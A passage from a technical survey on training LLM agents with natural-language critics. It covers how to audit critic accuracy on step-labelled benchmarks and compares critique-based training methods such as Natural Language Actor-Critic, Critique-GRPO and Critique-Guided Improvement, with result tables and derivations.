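Lin and colleagues also compared critics with the same trained 8B agent. The agent completed 90.5% of household tasks on its first attempt. A second attempt at the failed tasks raised this to 95.0% with the trained 8B critic and 94.5% with an ordinary Qwen3-32B as critic. On WebShop, the larger critic did slightly better, with 80.0% against 78.5%. The clearest benefit of training was shorter critiques, which averaged 57 tokens on household tasks, compared with 527 for the larger model.

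In both ECHO and ICRL, the critic gives its advice after a complete run, for the agent to use in a new attempt from the start. ECHO's prompt also forbids the critic to refer to particular replies. Neither method was tested on customer service, where a critic would have to catch the premature modification before the tool runs.

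## Testing whether a critic is accurate

In the CAST experiments, GPT-4.1's critiques lowered an agent's success by nearly nine points. A developer can find out whether a critic is this bad before training on its output. The audit has four parts:

1. Collect runs from the agent and have people label the steps.
2. Measure how often the critic flags a good step (a false alarm) and how often it passes a bad one (a miss).
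3. Measure how often it finds the first error in a run.
4. Check whether an agent that follows its advice completes more tasks.

The fourth comes closest to what the developer wants to know. The first three help to explain the result.

### Labelling a sample of steps

The test sample should resemble the runs the critic will judge in training. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for judges of computer-use agents, draws on many agents because they differ in style and in how they fail. A developer training one agent can sample that agent's runs, but should include successful ones, since they contain most of the good steps. The critic's accuracy on steps with tool calls should be measured separately. In *Sci-PRM*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5-Mini judged steps without tool calls fairly well and steps with them much worse.

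AgentProcessBench, which has 1,000 runs and 8,509 labelled steps, is a good example of how to do the labelling. Five language models attempted the same 200 tasks, so the runs contain a variety of mistakes. Annotators labelled each step correct, incorrect or neutral. Neutral covers reasonable attempts that achieve little, such as opening a valid web address that returns an error. Steps that build on an uncorrected error count as incorrect. The annotators' agreement was 89.1%, which corresponds to a Cohen's kappa (a measure that discounts agreement by chance) of 0.767.

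The annotators could look at labels suggested by three language models, which might have influenced them. Fan and colleagues had a separate group relabel 100 runs without the suggestions, and these labels matched the originals on 84.06% of steps. The final labels matched the three models on only 66.9% to 72.1% of steps, so the annotators were not just copying. People who follow the same instructions still disagree on 11% to 16% of steps, which puts a rough ceiling on a critic's measured accuracy.

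Agreement on whether an agent broke a rule can be much lower. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), two people labelled 120 runs from τ²-bench. They agreed on policy compliance in 65% of runs at first and in 74% after settling on a common criterion, with a kappa of only 0.31. If two people read a rule differently, there is no single standard to judge a critic against, so the developer should clarify the rule before blaming the critic.

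Benchmark results used in place of human labels also contain errors. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a τ²-bench customer who cancels two reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the benchmark marked the run as failed because its answer key listed $1,628, which included the cancelled flights. Judged against that result, a critic that approved the agent's answer would appear to have missed an error.

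### False alarms and misses

Suppose a run has 20 steps, 2 of them wrong. A critic flags 15% of good steps and 80% of bad ones. On average it raises

$$18\times 0.15 = 2.7 \text{ false alarms} \quad\text{and}\quad 2\times 0.80 = 1.6 \text{ true ones}$$

so 2.7 of its 4.3 flags, or about 63%, are wrong. Yet it judges 84.5% of the steps correctly. The problem is that there are nine times as many good steps as bad ones. For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 9%, and for 90% of them to be right, to about 1%.

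About 17% of the same critic's flags would be wrong on AgentProcessBench's failed τ²-bench runs, where 48% of steps are incorrect, compared with about 68% on the successful runs, where 8% are incorrect. A developer should therefore measure the two error rates separately, then use them to calculate the share of wrong flags for the mix of runs in training.

The sample needs enough bad steps to estimate how many of them the critic catches. With 1,000 labelled steps, 100 of them bad, the 95% margin of error is about 2 points for the false-alarm rate but 8 points for the share of bad steps caught. The real margins are wider because steps in the same run tend to go wrong together.

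Overall accuracy hides all this. In the benchmark that accompanies *SeekJudge* (2026), only about 500 of 5,000 steps are errors, so a critic that approved everything would be 90% accurate without finding a single one. In AgentProcessBench, about 63% of all labels are +1, going by the published shares. That puts the scores of the 20 language models that Fan and colleagues tested as critics in a different light. These are some of them, in percent:

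| Critic | Labels matched | First error found | Labels matched, τ²-bench | First error found, τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, thinking | 81.6 | 65.8 | 83.4 | 63.6 |
| Kimi-K2.5, thinking | 75.9 | 62.4 | 78.3 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 74.8 | 61.1 | 80.4 | 58.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 68.5 | 52.0 | 71.8 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.1 | 40.7 | 58.5 | 42.8 |
| Approving every step | about 63 | – | about 66 | – |

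Qwen3-8B did worse than a program that labels every step "correct". On the BFCL runs, where about 77% of steps are correct, only three of the 20 models beat that program.

Fan and colleagues also trained one model with GRPO on 800 of the runs, using the share of matched labels as the reward. Its score on the other 200 runs rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. A model could get from 55% to 63% by learning only that most steps are correct, but the rest of the gain requires telling good steps from bad ones. Fan and colleagues don't report false alarms and misses for the trained model. They also don't say whether they kept the five runs of each task together when they split the data, so some of the gain may be specific to those tasks.

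All of these models date from early 2026 or before. *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (2026) applies the same three labels to a different set of runs and ranks GPT-5.5 first and GPT-5.4 second on agreement with people, so the best current critics probably score above 81.6% on AgentProcessBench. But the smaller models in that comparison, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, still weren't good enough to judge steps, and small models are the cheapest to run on every step.

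False alarms can also be measured without human labels. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into automatic checks on tool calls, replays its checks over runs that passed their task and counts the calls the checks would have refused. In such runs, one airline rule would have refused 5 of the 6 booking calls, and an early version of a telecom rule would have refused 95.9% of payment requests. The same test works for a language-model critic. The test can't measure missed errors, and a few of the refused calls may have been mistakes that did no harm.

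### Finding the first error

Every critic in the table found the first error less often than it matched labels. This is partly arithmetic. Suppose the critic in the 20-step example faces a run whose first error is at step 8. It has to pass seven good steps and then flag the eighth, which it does with probability

$$0.85^7 \times 0.80 \approx 0.26$$

if its mistakes are independent. So a critic that is right about 84.5% of steps would find the first error in only about a quarter of such runs.

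The critics were less accurate on longer runs. On the longest quarter of runs in each part of AgentProcessBench, their agreement with the labels was 4 to 13 points lower, and they found the first error 11 to 22 points less often. This matters for customer service because first errors in τ²-bench runs tend to come late, after the agent has looked up the account and a new request or a policy rule complicates the task.

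Fan and colleagues' measure also counts a run without errors as a success if the critic flags nothing, which favours lenient critics. ProcessBench, a benchmark of mathematical solutions, has a better scoring method, described in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026). It reports a critic's accuracy separately for solutions with and without errors, then takes the harmonic mean of the two. A critic that approves everything scores 0% on the first and 100% on the second, so its harmonic mean is 0.

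Some apparent failures are disagreements about which step to report. *AgentAtlas* (2026) reports that models come within one step of the error much more often than they find the exact step, probably because some models named the tool result that exposed the error, while the labels marked the decision that caused it. The critic's prompt should specify which one to report, since reporting a neighbouring step penalizes the wrong action. In the exchange task, a critic that blames the second modifying call instead of the first has made a real mistake.

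Training can improve this skill without any step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards models only for correctly judging whether a whole run succeeded. Their first-error accuracy on AgentProcessBench still rose, by 5.4 points for Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, 4.5 for Qwen3-8B-Thinking and 2.5 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The gains were smaller than in mathematics, which the paper attributes to agents often failing because of something they didn't do. If an agent never asks "anything else?", no step contains the omission, so the critic has to mark the call that came too soon as the error.

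### Choosing between two actions

In a simpler test, the critic must choose the better of two possible next actions. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) contains 984 such pairs, built from four tool-use benchmarks. Some pairs contrast the next action in a partly completed reference solution with a wrong action sampled from a model. For the others, a language model located the first error in a complete failed run and proposed a correction. Three more models then checked whether the action labelled correct was better, and people reviewed some of the disputed cases. In a sample of 100, the models' verdicts matched human judgment 96% of the time.

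Guessing gets 50% of the pairs right. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Critic | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-haiku | 91.5 | 93.0 | 45.9 | 70.0 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5 | 87.3 | 82.5 | 44.1 | 83.7 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.1 | 68.6 | 35.2 | 45.0 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.5 | 66.2 | 30.1 | 37.8 | 49.4 |
| ToolPRM-GRPO (trained from Qwen3-4B) | 84.7 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 70.0 | 78.6 |

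Critics trained to judge mathematics or web browsing averaged between 49% and 53%, so their skill didn't carry over to tool calls.

ToolPRM-GRPO has the best average, but only because of BFCL. Without BFCL, it averages 76.0%, compared with 84.8% for Claude and 84.5% for GPT-5. Its training data included other pairs from BFCL. GPT-5, Claude and Gemini-2.5-flash all scored below the 50% expected from guessing on BFCL, so something in those pairs consistently misleads strong models. In one published example, a copying tool only accepts files in the current folder, and the tempting wrong action ignores this restriction. Wrong labels could also explain the low scores. GPT-5 was one of the three models used to check the pairs, which makes its score of 44.1% hard to explain.

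Pairs built from single calls are easier to judge. *ToolRM* (Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025) found that all six prompted models it tested chose the correct call more than 80% of the time.

Neither test can detect a critic that flags too many correct actions as wrong. Each pair contains exactly one wrong action, so a critic could choose correctly every time and still reject both actions if it saw them separately. The scores are therefore much more relevant to a trainer who ranks sampled actions than to one who uses a critic's verdicts on single steps.

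### Whether the agent improves

Li, Yao and colleagues also used the critics to guide an agent on GTA and BFCL by choosing among eight samples. Critics that scored higher on the pairs helped more, and those that scored below 50% often made the agent perform worse than it did without a critic.

Fan and colleagues ran a similar test on GAIA. Each critic picked one of eight runs by keeping those it judged successful and then comparing their step labels. For all five critics, this solved between one and eight more tasks than taking the first run judged successful, assuming a test of 53 tasks, which fits the percentages. The best critic, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, reached 64.2%, compared with 49.1% for a majority vote. But Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 reached only 43.4%, so a developer would have done better with the majority vote than with that critic.

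When a critic comments on actions instead of ranking them, its effect also depends on how the agent responds. Saeidi and colleagues report that feedback from their trained critics led the agent to correct a faulty action in 82% to 88% of cases. At 85%, the agent in the 20-step example would correct 1.6 × 0.85, or about 1.4, errors per run and face 2.7 false alarms. The critic would add more errors than it removed if the agent replaced a good action with a bad one in more than about half of those false alarms. A critic whose flags are mostly wrong can therefore still help if the agent keeps most of the good actions it flags.

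The test should therefore record repairs and new errors separately, on the same tasks with and without the critic. It should also include runs in which the agent gets a second try without a critique, because some of the improvement may come from the extra try. *ParaRecover* (2026), a newer benchmark, similarly tests whether an agent can both locate the faulty step and decide how to recover from it.

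### Why some critics approve too much and others too little

Fan and colleagues found that their critics leaned towards approval. Even the best ones labelled too many bad and neutral steps as correct. GPT-4.1 in CAST did the opposite and flagged about two thirds of correct actions. The two set-ups differ in several ways at once:

| | AgentProcessBench | CAST |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Label every step of a finished run | Accept or reject one action before it executes |
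| Prompt | "strict but fair", with a neutral label and a list of harmless habits to ignore | Check rules, tool choice and arguments, then answer yes or no |
| Information | The whole run, including later tool results | The conversation up to the proposed action |
| Models | 20, from early 2026 or before | GPT-4.1 |

Both prompts contain the policy, so its presence alone can't explain the difference.

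Im's experiment tests some of the other explanations. It uses finished airline and retail runs from τ²-bench. In 11 of the 120 labelled runs, the agent made a change to the database that the policy forbade, such as cancelling a reservation that wasn't eligible. In another 55, the agent did everything right. Three models judged each complete run, with and without the policy document:

| Judge | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct runs failed (of 55) |
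|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |

GPT-4.1, the harsh critic in CAST, was lenient here, so harshness isn't a fixed trait of that model. Adding the policy to the prompt hardly affected the two older models, but with it GPT-5.6 Sol marked 73% of the correct runs as failures. A critic's judgments therefore depend on both the model and the information in its prompt, and the effect of one depends on the other. In *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026), two models given the same prompt template also differed. Qwen2.5-VL-72B recognized 85.2% of good actions and 33.5% of bad ones, while a thinking version of Qwen3-VL-32B recognized 63.2% of good actions and 80.5% of bad ones.

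Consistency doesn't show that a critic is accurate. GPT-4.1-mini gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of the experiment's 2,160 runs, but agreed with the benchmark's score on only 56.2%.

Im also used GPT-4.1-mini to check changes to the database before they happened, again with the policy. The model, which had earlier approved nearly everything, rejected a valid order change five times in one conversation. It received only the first 800 characters of each message, and the order's status started at character 950. In a second run, the shortened history left out the customer's proof of identity. Missing evidence is therefore a plausible cause of a critic's harshness, but Im traced it in just two runs and didn't repeat the experiment with a corrected checker. Im did compare shortened and full transcripts for judges of finished runs, and the results barely changed.

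Whether a critic judges before or after execution doesn't by itself determine how harsh it is. CAST's trained critics also judged actions before they executed, using the same information as GPT-4.1, and flagged only 15% to 18% of the correct ones. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a rule-based check that vetoes forbidden changes raised the success rate in τ²-bench's airline domain by 15 points (95% confidence interval 4 to 26). The verifier in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) judges finished runs. It rejected 61% of bad runs in both retail and airline, but also 17% of the correct retail runs and 41% of the correct airline runs (7 of 17).

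A neutral label gives a critic an option when it is unsure, whereas a yes-or-no question with a list of things to check may push it towards finding fault. None of these studies tested the effect of the prompt's wording, which would require showing one model the same steps with both prompts, before and after execution. A developer should therefore audit a critic with the exact model, prompt and information it will have in training, and repeat the audit after changing any of them.

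## Training on actions revised after a critique

A critic that passes its audit still produces text, while the policy-gradient formula needs a number. The most direct way round this is to let the agent act on the critique, then train it to act that way unprompted. For a single step, the procedure is:

1. The agent reads the history s and proposes an action a.
2. The critic writes a critique c of that action.
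3. The agent reads s, a and c and writes a revised action a′. This is usually the same language model with a different prompt.
4. The trainer adjusts the weights to make a′ more probable given s alone.

In the simplest version, the last step minimizes

$$L(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(a' \mid s)$$

During training, the model's input leaves out both the critique and the original action, so the agent learns to produce the revised action from the information it will have when it works without critiques.

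In the exchange task, the history ends with the customer agreeing to the first replacement. The proposed action is the premature modifying call, and the revised action is a question about the other item. If the critique raises the chance of this question from 4% to 80%, as in the ICRL example, training the agent to imitate the revised actions perfectly would make it ask the question 80% of the time without a critic. The agent would also learn the revisions that make up the other 20%, unless the trainer filters out bad ones, as CAST does by keeping only runs that scored 1.

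### Why the critique has to disappear

A trainer could skip the last step and treat the conversation with the critic as one longer task. The model answers, reads a critique and answers again, and the trainer uses GRPO to reward both answers. Song and colleagues used this as a baseline. The update for the second answer makes a good revision more likely given a critique, which is of little use to an agent that must act correctly before it receives one.

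On Knights and Knaves, a puzzle about who is lying, first answers were right 35.2% of the time after this two-answer training and 37.3% after ordinary GRPO. On Shortest Path, which asks for a route through a grid, the figures were 38.4% and 38.5%. But on Binary Matrix, another puzzle, they were 95.0% and 12.5%. The same weights produce both answers, so a skill learned in revision sometimes carries over to first answers. Song and colleagues say that it generally doesn't, which is true on most of their tasks, but developers should measure first answers separately instead of assuming either result.

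Even after the critique is removed from the prompt, its wording can survive in the revised answer. An agent trained on "As the critique points out, I should ask first" would learn to cite critiques that don't exist. Song and colleagues therefore tell the model not to mention the critique or its earlier attempt, and Hong and colleagues do the same. For QwQ-32B, which reasons at length before each action, Hong and colleagues also have the model rewrite its reasoning in a separate pass so that it relies only on the history. Even with the wording cleaned up, the agent still learns to guess if the critique relied on hindsight.

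### A critic that predicts the rest of the run

Hong and colleagues' method, Natural Language Actor-Critic, applies the four steps to τ-bench. For each action, the critic writes a short prediction of how the run will continue. It then judges whether the action was optimal and, if it wasn't, writes one sentence on how to improve it.

An untrained model can write such predictions, but they may be wrong. The critic learns to make better ones from single transitions, each consisting of a history, an action and the response that followed. The idea comes from the *Bellman backup* in ordinary reinforcement learning. There, a number Q estimates the total reward that will follow an action, and training pulls each estimate towards a target built from the next one:

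$$Q(s_t,a_t) \;\leftarrow\; r_t + Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$$

The estimate at step t + 1 uses one more real event, so it should be slightly better than the estimate at step t. Repeating the update passes information about the end of a run back one step at a time.

The *language Bellman backup* replaces the sum with text. The trainer shows the model the actual response to the action and asks it to predict the rest of the run. The model then combines the response and the prediction into one text, giving more weight to the response, and adds a verdict. The trainer then teaches the critic to write this text without seeing the response. A slowly updated copy of the model supplies the targets so that they don't shift with every update.

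In the exchange task, the critic learns to predict the failure from progressively earlier steps. The second modifying call returns an error, so the critic learns to predict that such a call will fail. One step earlier, the customer names the second item, and the target text for that step combines this request with the predicted failure. Although the first modifying call returns a success message, its target now reads roughly: "The first change goes through, the customer asks for another, and that one fails." The verdict on the first call is therefore "No". In practice, the critic may learn this sooner, because its prompt already includes the rule allowing one modification per order.

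Hong and colleagues had the critic sample one possible future before giving its verdict, though it could sample several. One is enough when the customer has announced "a couple of exchanges". Otherwise, the sampled future may or may not include a second request, and the verdict will depend on whether it does.

Learning from single transitions also lets the trainer reuse old data, whereas PPO and GRPO need fresh runs from the current agent. The method stores transitions and trains more often on those where the critic's prediction was furthest from its target. Hong and colleagues do this because many actions in failed runs are fine, which agrees with the human step labels in AgentProcessBench. The critic's error is a rough guide to where the agent likely went wrong.

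### From the revised action to the agent

After the critique, the model in Hong and colleagues' example replaces the modifying call with a message asking the customer to "confirm that there are no other orders you wish to modify". This is much better than the original call, but it asks about other orders, when the danger is another item in the same order. A customer who takes the question literally could answer that there are no other orders. The agent then learns to imitate this flawed message.

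The method doesn't check whether the revised action is better than the original. The revised action never runs in the simulator, and the imitation loss contains no reward. The outcome reward reaches the agent only through the critic, which learns from it what to predict. The method therefore uses little simulator time, but the agent can pick up the critic's mistakes. Hong and colleagues prove that their training procedure leads to an optimal policy, but the proof assumes that revision never makes an action worse.

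The same model acts as agent, critic and reviser, and the training eventually damages its ability to follow the prompts for those roles. In every run, the score fell to 0 if training went on long enough. Hong and colleagues avoided this by stopping early. A penalty for drifting from the original model also prevented the collapse, but the longer training it allowed brought no significant improvement.

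### The customer-service results

Hong and colleagues trained on 2,500 retail scenarios and tested on 500 others, plus 500 airline scenarios to see how well the training transferred to a different set of rules. The scores are success rates, averaged over three training runs:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, retail | Qwen2.5-7B, airline | QwQ-32B, retail | QwQ-32B, airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection fine-tuning | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
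| PPO | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| GRPO | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Revision without a learned critic | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Natural Language Actor-Critic | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.43 |

For the 7B model, the ten-point lead over GRPO on retail tasks is too large to be explained by the choice of test tasks. For QwQ-32B, the lead over PPO is only four points on retail and two on airline. With 500 tasks, the difference between two agents tested once each has a standard error of about three points. Averaging three runs reduces that somewhat, but the airline lead could easily be noise. The stronger model may have less to gain because it finds good actions more often by sampling, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

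The airline scores also don't show that training on retail tasks improved airline performance. Hong and colleagues report no results for the untrained models, so the methods may all have lowered airline performance by different amounts, as happened with the 4B agent in the CAST experiments. The table supports only the weaker claim that agents trained with the critique method did better on airline tasks than agents trained with the other methods.

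The fourth row tests what the critic adds by having the agent revise its action after reading four of its own runs instead of a critique. On retail tasks, this scored well below PPO for both models, and 18 and 21 points below the full method. Asking an agent to reconsider is therefore not enough, though the test also fills the prompt with long transcripts, which may be hard to use. A more informative test would keep the critique prompt but leave the critic untrained. Without that test, we can't tell how much the language Bellman backup contributes beyond asking the model for a critique.

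Hong and colleagues trained each method for 30,720 gradient steps but didn't match compute. (This number equals 30 iterations times a batch of 1,024, so it may count training examples instead of weight updates.) For every example, the critique method generates an action, a critique, a prediction, a target text and a revised action, and QwQ-32B also has to rewrite its reasoning. GRPO generates none of these extra texts but needs eight complete runs of each task. The difference in compute could favour either method, so a developer with a fixed budget can't tell from the table which one would work better.

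### A baseline that survives a good critic

Instead of imitating every revision, a trainer can check which revisions worked. Song and colleagues do this in a method they call Self Distillation, although it trains on whole revised answers and doesn't match token probabilities. For a question x, the model writes N first answers, receives a critique of each and writes N revised answers y′ᵢ with rewards r′ᵢ. The update is

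$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (r'_i - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y'_i \mid x)$$

where b is a baseline.

GRPO would usually use the average reward of the revised answers as the baseline. Suppose all eight first answers fail, the critiques explain why, and all eight revised answers succeed. The average is then 1, so every advantage is 1 − 1 = 0 and the agent learns nothing from the critiques. The group is silent again, this time because every answer succeeded. As the critic improves, more groups become silent and the agent learns less from it. With eight answers per group, 92% of groups are silent if critiques lead to success 99% of the time.

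Song and colleagues instead set b to the average reward of the *first* answers. In the same group, b is 0 and every revised answer gets an advantage of +1. If a quarter of the first answers had succeeded, a correct revision would get +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. The advantage of a correct revision approaches 0 only as the first answers become reliable, and by then the agent no longer needs the critique.

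Averaging over many groups makes the difference clearer. Write p₀ for the success rate of first answers and p₁ for that of revised answers, and treat both baselines as fixed at these average values. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r'-p_0)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r'-p_1)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\big] + (p_1-p_0)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\big]$$

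A revised-answer baseline provides only the term with r′ − p₁, which favours good revisions over bad ones and vanishes as p₁ approaches 1. The term with p₁ − p₀ is plain imitation of the revised answers, weighted by how much the critiques raised the success rate. The weight is zero if the critiques made no difference and negative if they made the answers worse, as GPT-4.1's critiques did in the CAST experiments. A negative weight pushes the model away from the revised answers. This gives some protection against a bad critic, which the unfiltered imitation in Natural Language Actor-Critic lacks.

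In principle, the update should also correct for the model having seen a critique when it wrote y′. The exact correction multiplies each answer's contribution by its probability without the critique divided by its probability with it. The update then points in the right direction on average with either baseline, and the only problem with the revised-answer baseline is that so many groups contribute nothing to the update. But the ratio is a product over every token in the answer, so a few answers can dominate the update. Song and colleagues left the correction out because it made training less stable and less successful, even when they clipped the ratios. ICRL applies a capped ratio to each token, and its results got worse when this was removed. Neither choice has been shown to be safe for long agent runs.

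Song and colleagues also tried imitating only the correct revisions. This did worse than their method because, without a baseline, the wrong revisions contribute nothing to training.

### Predicting the critique

Their other method, Feedback Modeling, trains the model to predict the critique itself. It keeps the two-answer GRPO training and adds the loss

$$-\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y)$$

where y is an answer and c is the critique it received. In the exchange task, the model would see the premature call and learn to write "This uses up the order's only modification." The added loss never shows it a better action. The hope is that learning to recognize the mistake changes the shared weights in a way that also makes the mistake less likely.

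The critique-prediction loss provides a signal on every token of the critique, even if every answer in the group failed. The reward provides no signal in that case. Song and colleagues prove that when a fraction ε of answers succeed, the signal-to-noise ratio of a single answer's gradient is at most √ε in any direction. Just determining which way to update the model therefore takes on the order of 1/ε answers, or about 100 at a 1% success rate. They also show, in a simplified model, that the critique-prediction loss changes the model's internal representation in directions that the reward barely affects. They don't prove that these changes improve the answers, so the evidence that the method works comes from the experiments.

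In those experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was the learner, and the much larger Qwen3-235B wrote the critiques. The scores are for first answers, with no critique available:

| Task | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO on two answers | Self Distillation | Feedback Modeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
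| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500, trained on DAPO problems | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| MATH500, trained on DeepMath problems | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| LitBench (stories, out of 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (out of 10) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

Both methods beat both kinds of GRPO in every row, by a wide margin on two of the puzzles and by a few points in mathematics. Song and colleagues attribute the difference in margins to how closely the training problems resemble the test problems. The same generators produce the training and test puzzles, while MATH500 differs from the training problems.

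To check whether the content of the critiques mattered, Song and colleagues replaced each one with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. Self Distillation then did worse on both the puzzle and the mathematics, so the gain didn't come just from a second try. Some of it may still come from the size of the critic, since 200 words from a 235B model can contain a lot of knowledge. They don't report a comparison with the obvious alternative of training the small model on the large model's own solutions.

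A model trained to predict critiques can also criticize its own answers after deployment. Song and colleagues let such a model critique and revise its answers up to five times on Knights and Knaves and MATH500. Its answers improved more than those of a model trained without critique prediction, though the improvement levelled off after a few rounds.

None of these tasks involves tools. In customer service, a second attempt requires rerunning the simulated customer, who may behave differently, so a difference between the first and second attempts could come from the customer as well as from the critique.

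### Revising only when every attempt fails

Revising every answer requires a critique and a second answer, even for questions the model already handles well. Critique-GRPO, introduced by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (2025), avoids most of this extra work. It asks for revisions only when every first answer in a group has failed, which gives GRPO no training signal.

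The method adds a few revised answers to the group, choosing correct ones if there are any, and computes one average reward across first and revised answers. With four failed answers and one correct revision, the average is 0.2. Zhang and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation, so the revision gets an advantage of +0.8 and each failure gets −0.2. The failed first answers always keep the average down. If revised answers filled the group, a good critic could raise the average and shrink the advantage of each correct revision. The model then trains on the revised answer with only the question as context.

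They also change how much each token in a revised answer counts. In place of the usual probability ratio, they use

$$\rho = \frac{\pi}{\pi+\gamma}$$

where π is the token's current probability without the critique and γ is a constant between 0 and 1. The slope of this function determines how strongly each token pulls on the weights. With γ = 0.1, a token with a probability of 4% gets about twice the weight of one with a probability of 80%. Zhang and colleagues want the model to learn what it finds unfamiliar, whereas ICRL gives the least weight to the words that the critique made much more likely.

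They trained on 4,000 mathematics problems and tested on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge. These are average scores, in percent:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 53.2 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 63.8 |
| Dr.GRPO, an adjusted version of GRPO | 42.7 | 64.5 |
| Critique-GRPO, told only that the answer is wrong | 44.6 | 66.0 |
| Critique-GRPO, also told the correct answer | 45.3 | 66.3 |
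| Critique-GRPO, with step-by-step critiques | 47.1 | 68.3 |

About two fifths of the gain over Dr.GRPO appeared when the "critique" was a fixed sentence calling the solution incorrect. That sentence contains no more information than the reward, so this part of the gain must come from the extra attempts and how the method trains on them. An ablation on the 7B model supports this. Adding one randomly chosen revision per group raised the average by 0.6 points, choosing correct revisions added 0.7, and the new token weights added 3.1. The weights apply only to revised answers, so they would have no effect without the revisions. Still, much of a gain attributed to "language feedback" can come from training details like these.

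Detailed critiques did help on the hardest questions. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the 7B model still failed all four attempts on 29% of its training questions. Telling it that its answers were wrong led to a correct revision on 7% of these questions, while step-by-step critiques did so on 55%. Giving it the correct answer also worked on only 7%, which is surprising because the model could have copied it. An explanation of where the reasoning went wrong was evidently easier to use than the answer alone.

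The critic doesn't have to be a stronger model. Qwen3-8B averaged 68.1% when it critiqued its own answers, almost the same as with GPT-4o's critiques. The average over eight benchmarks is a better guide to the effect of self-critique than the headline gain of 16.7 points over GRPO on the AIME 2024 competition. That gain corresponds to five problems out of 30, and the main table for that experiment shows a gain of ten points, or three problems.

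Zhang and colleagues got better results from training on revisions during GRPO than after it. Their 7B model reached 47.1% when revision and GRPO ran together, compared with 43.2% when it was trained on its corrected failures only after GRPO had finished. Their own experiments include no tool use, but in the ICRL experiments Critique-GRPO also beat GRPO on shopping, household and search tasks.

### Keeping the critic after training

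Training an agent with critiques in view is reasonable if the critic will still be available when the agent is used. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) do this in *The Lighthouse of Language* with a method called Critique-Guided Improvement. At every step, the agent proposes five actions and the critic writes a critique of each. The critic assesses whether the action helps with the task, is allowed and is efficient, then grades it and suggests a change. The agent reads all five critiques and writes the action that the environment will execute.

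The agent and the critic both start from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The critic learns from critiques that GPT-4o wrote during runs that ended in success. GPT-4o could see an expert solution but was told not to mention it. The agent then trains on two kinds of data from its own successful runs. Complete runs with the critiques removed teach it to do the task, and revised actions with the critique left in the prompt teach it to use advice. Collection and training run for three rounds, and each round starts again from the original model to limit drift.

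Yang and colleagues tested on online shopping (WebShop), simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld) and crafting items from recipes (TextCraft):

| Agent | WebShop | ScienceWorld | TextCraft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 13.5 | 14.5 | 10.0 | 12.7 |
| Untrained, with trained critic | 56.8 | 68.5 | 59.0 | 61.4 |
| Fine-tuned on expert runs | 76.1 | 32.9 | 46.0 | 51.7 |
| Fine-tuned on expert runs, with trained critic | 74.7 | 55.9 | 56.0 | 62.2 |
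| Three rounds of fine-tuning, no critic | 78.2 | 41.4 | 55.0 | 58.2 |
| Critique-Guided Improvement, with critic | 76.2 | 78.4 | 68.0 | 74.2 |

The trained critic helped the untrained agent greatly, while the untrained agent's own critiques lowered its average score from 12.7 to 10.2. The critic helped the fine-tuned agent much less. Yang and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning makes an agent worse at taking advice. Results on the science tasks support this conclusion, since the fine-tuned agent scored 12.6 points below the untrained agent when both used the same critic.

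Training on critique–action pairs fixes this. After one round, with the critic present, the agent averaged 68.5 if it had been trained on the pairs and 50.4 if it hadn't. The fine-tuned agent in the table scored slightly above 50.4 without a critic, so an agent that hasn't practised using critiques may get nothing from them.

These results show that an agent and a critic can work well together, but not how well the agent performs alone, because Yang and colleagues don't report the final agent's score without its critic. The comparison with three rounds of ordinary fine-tuning is also uneven, because Critique-Guided Improvement generates eleven outputs at each step (five proposals, five critiques and a final action), while the fine-tuned agent generates one.

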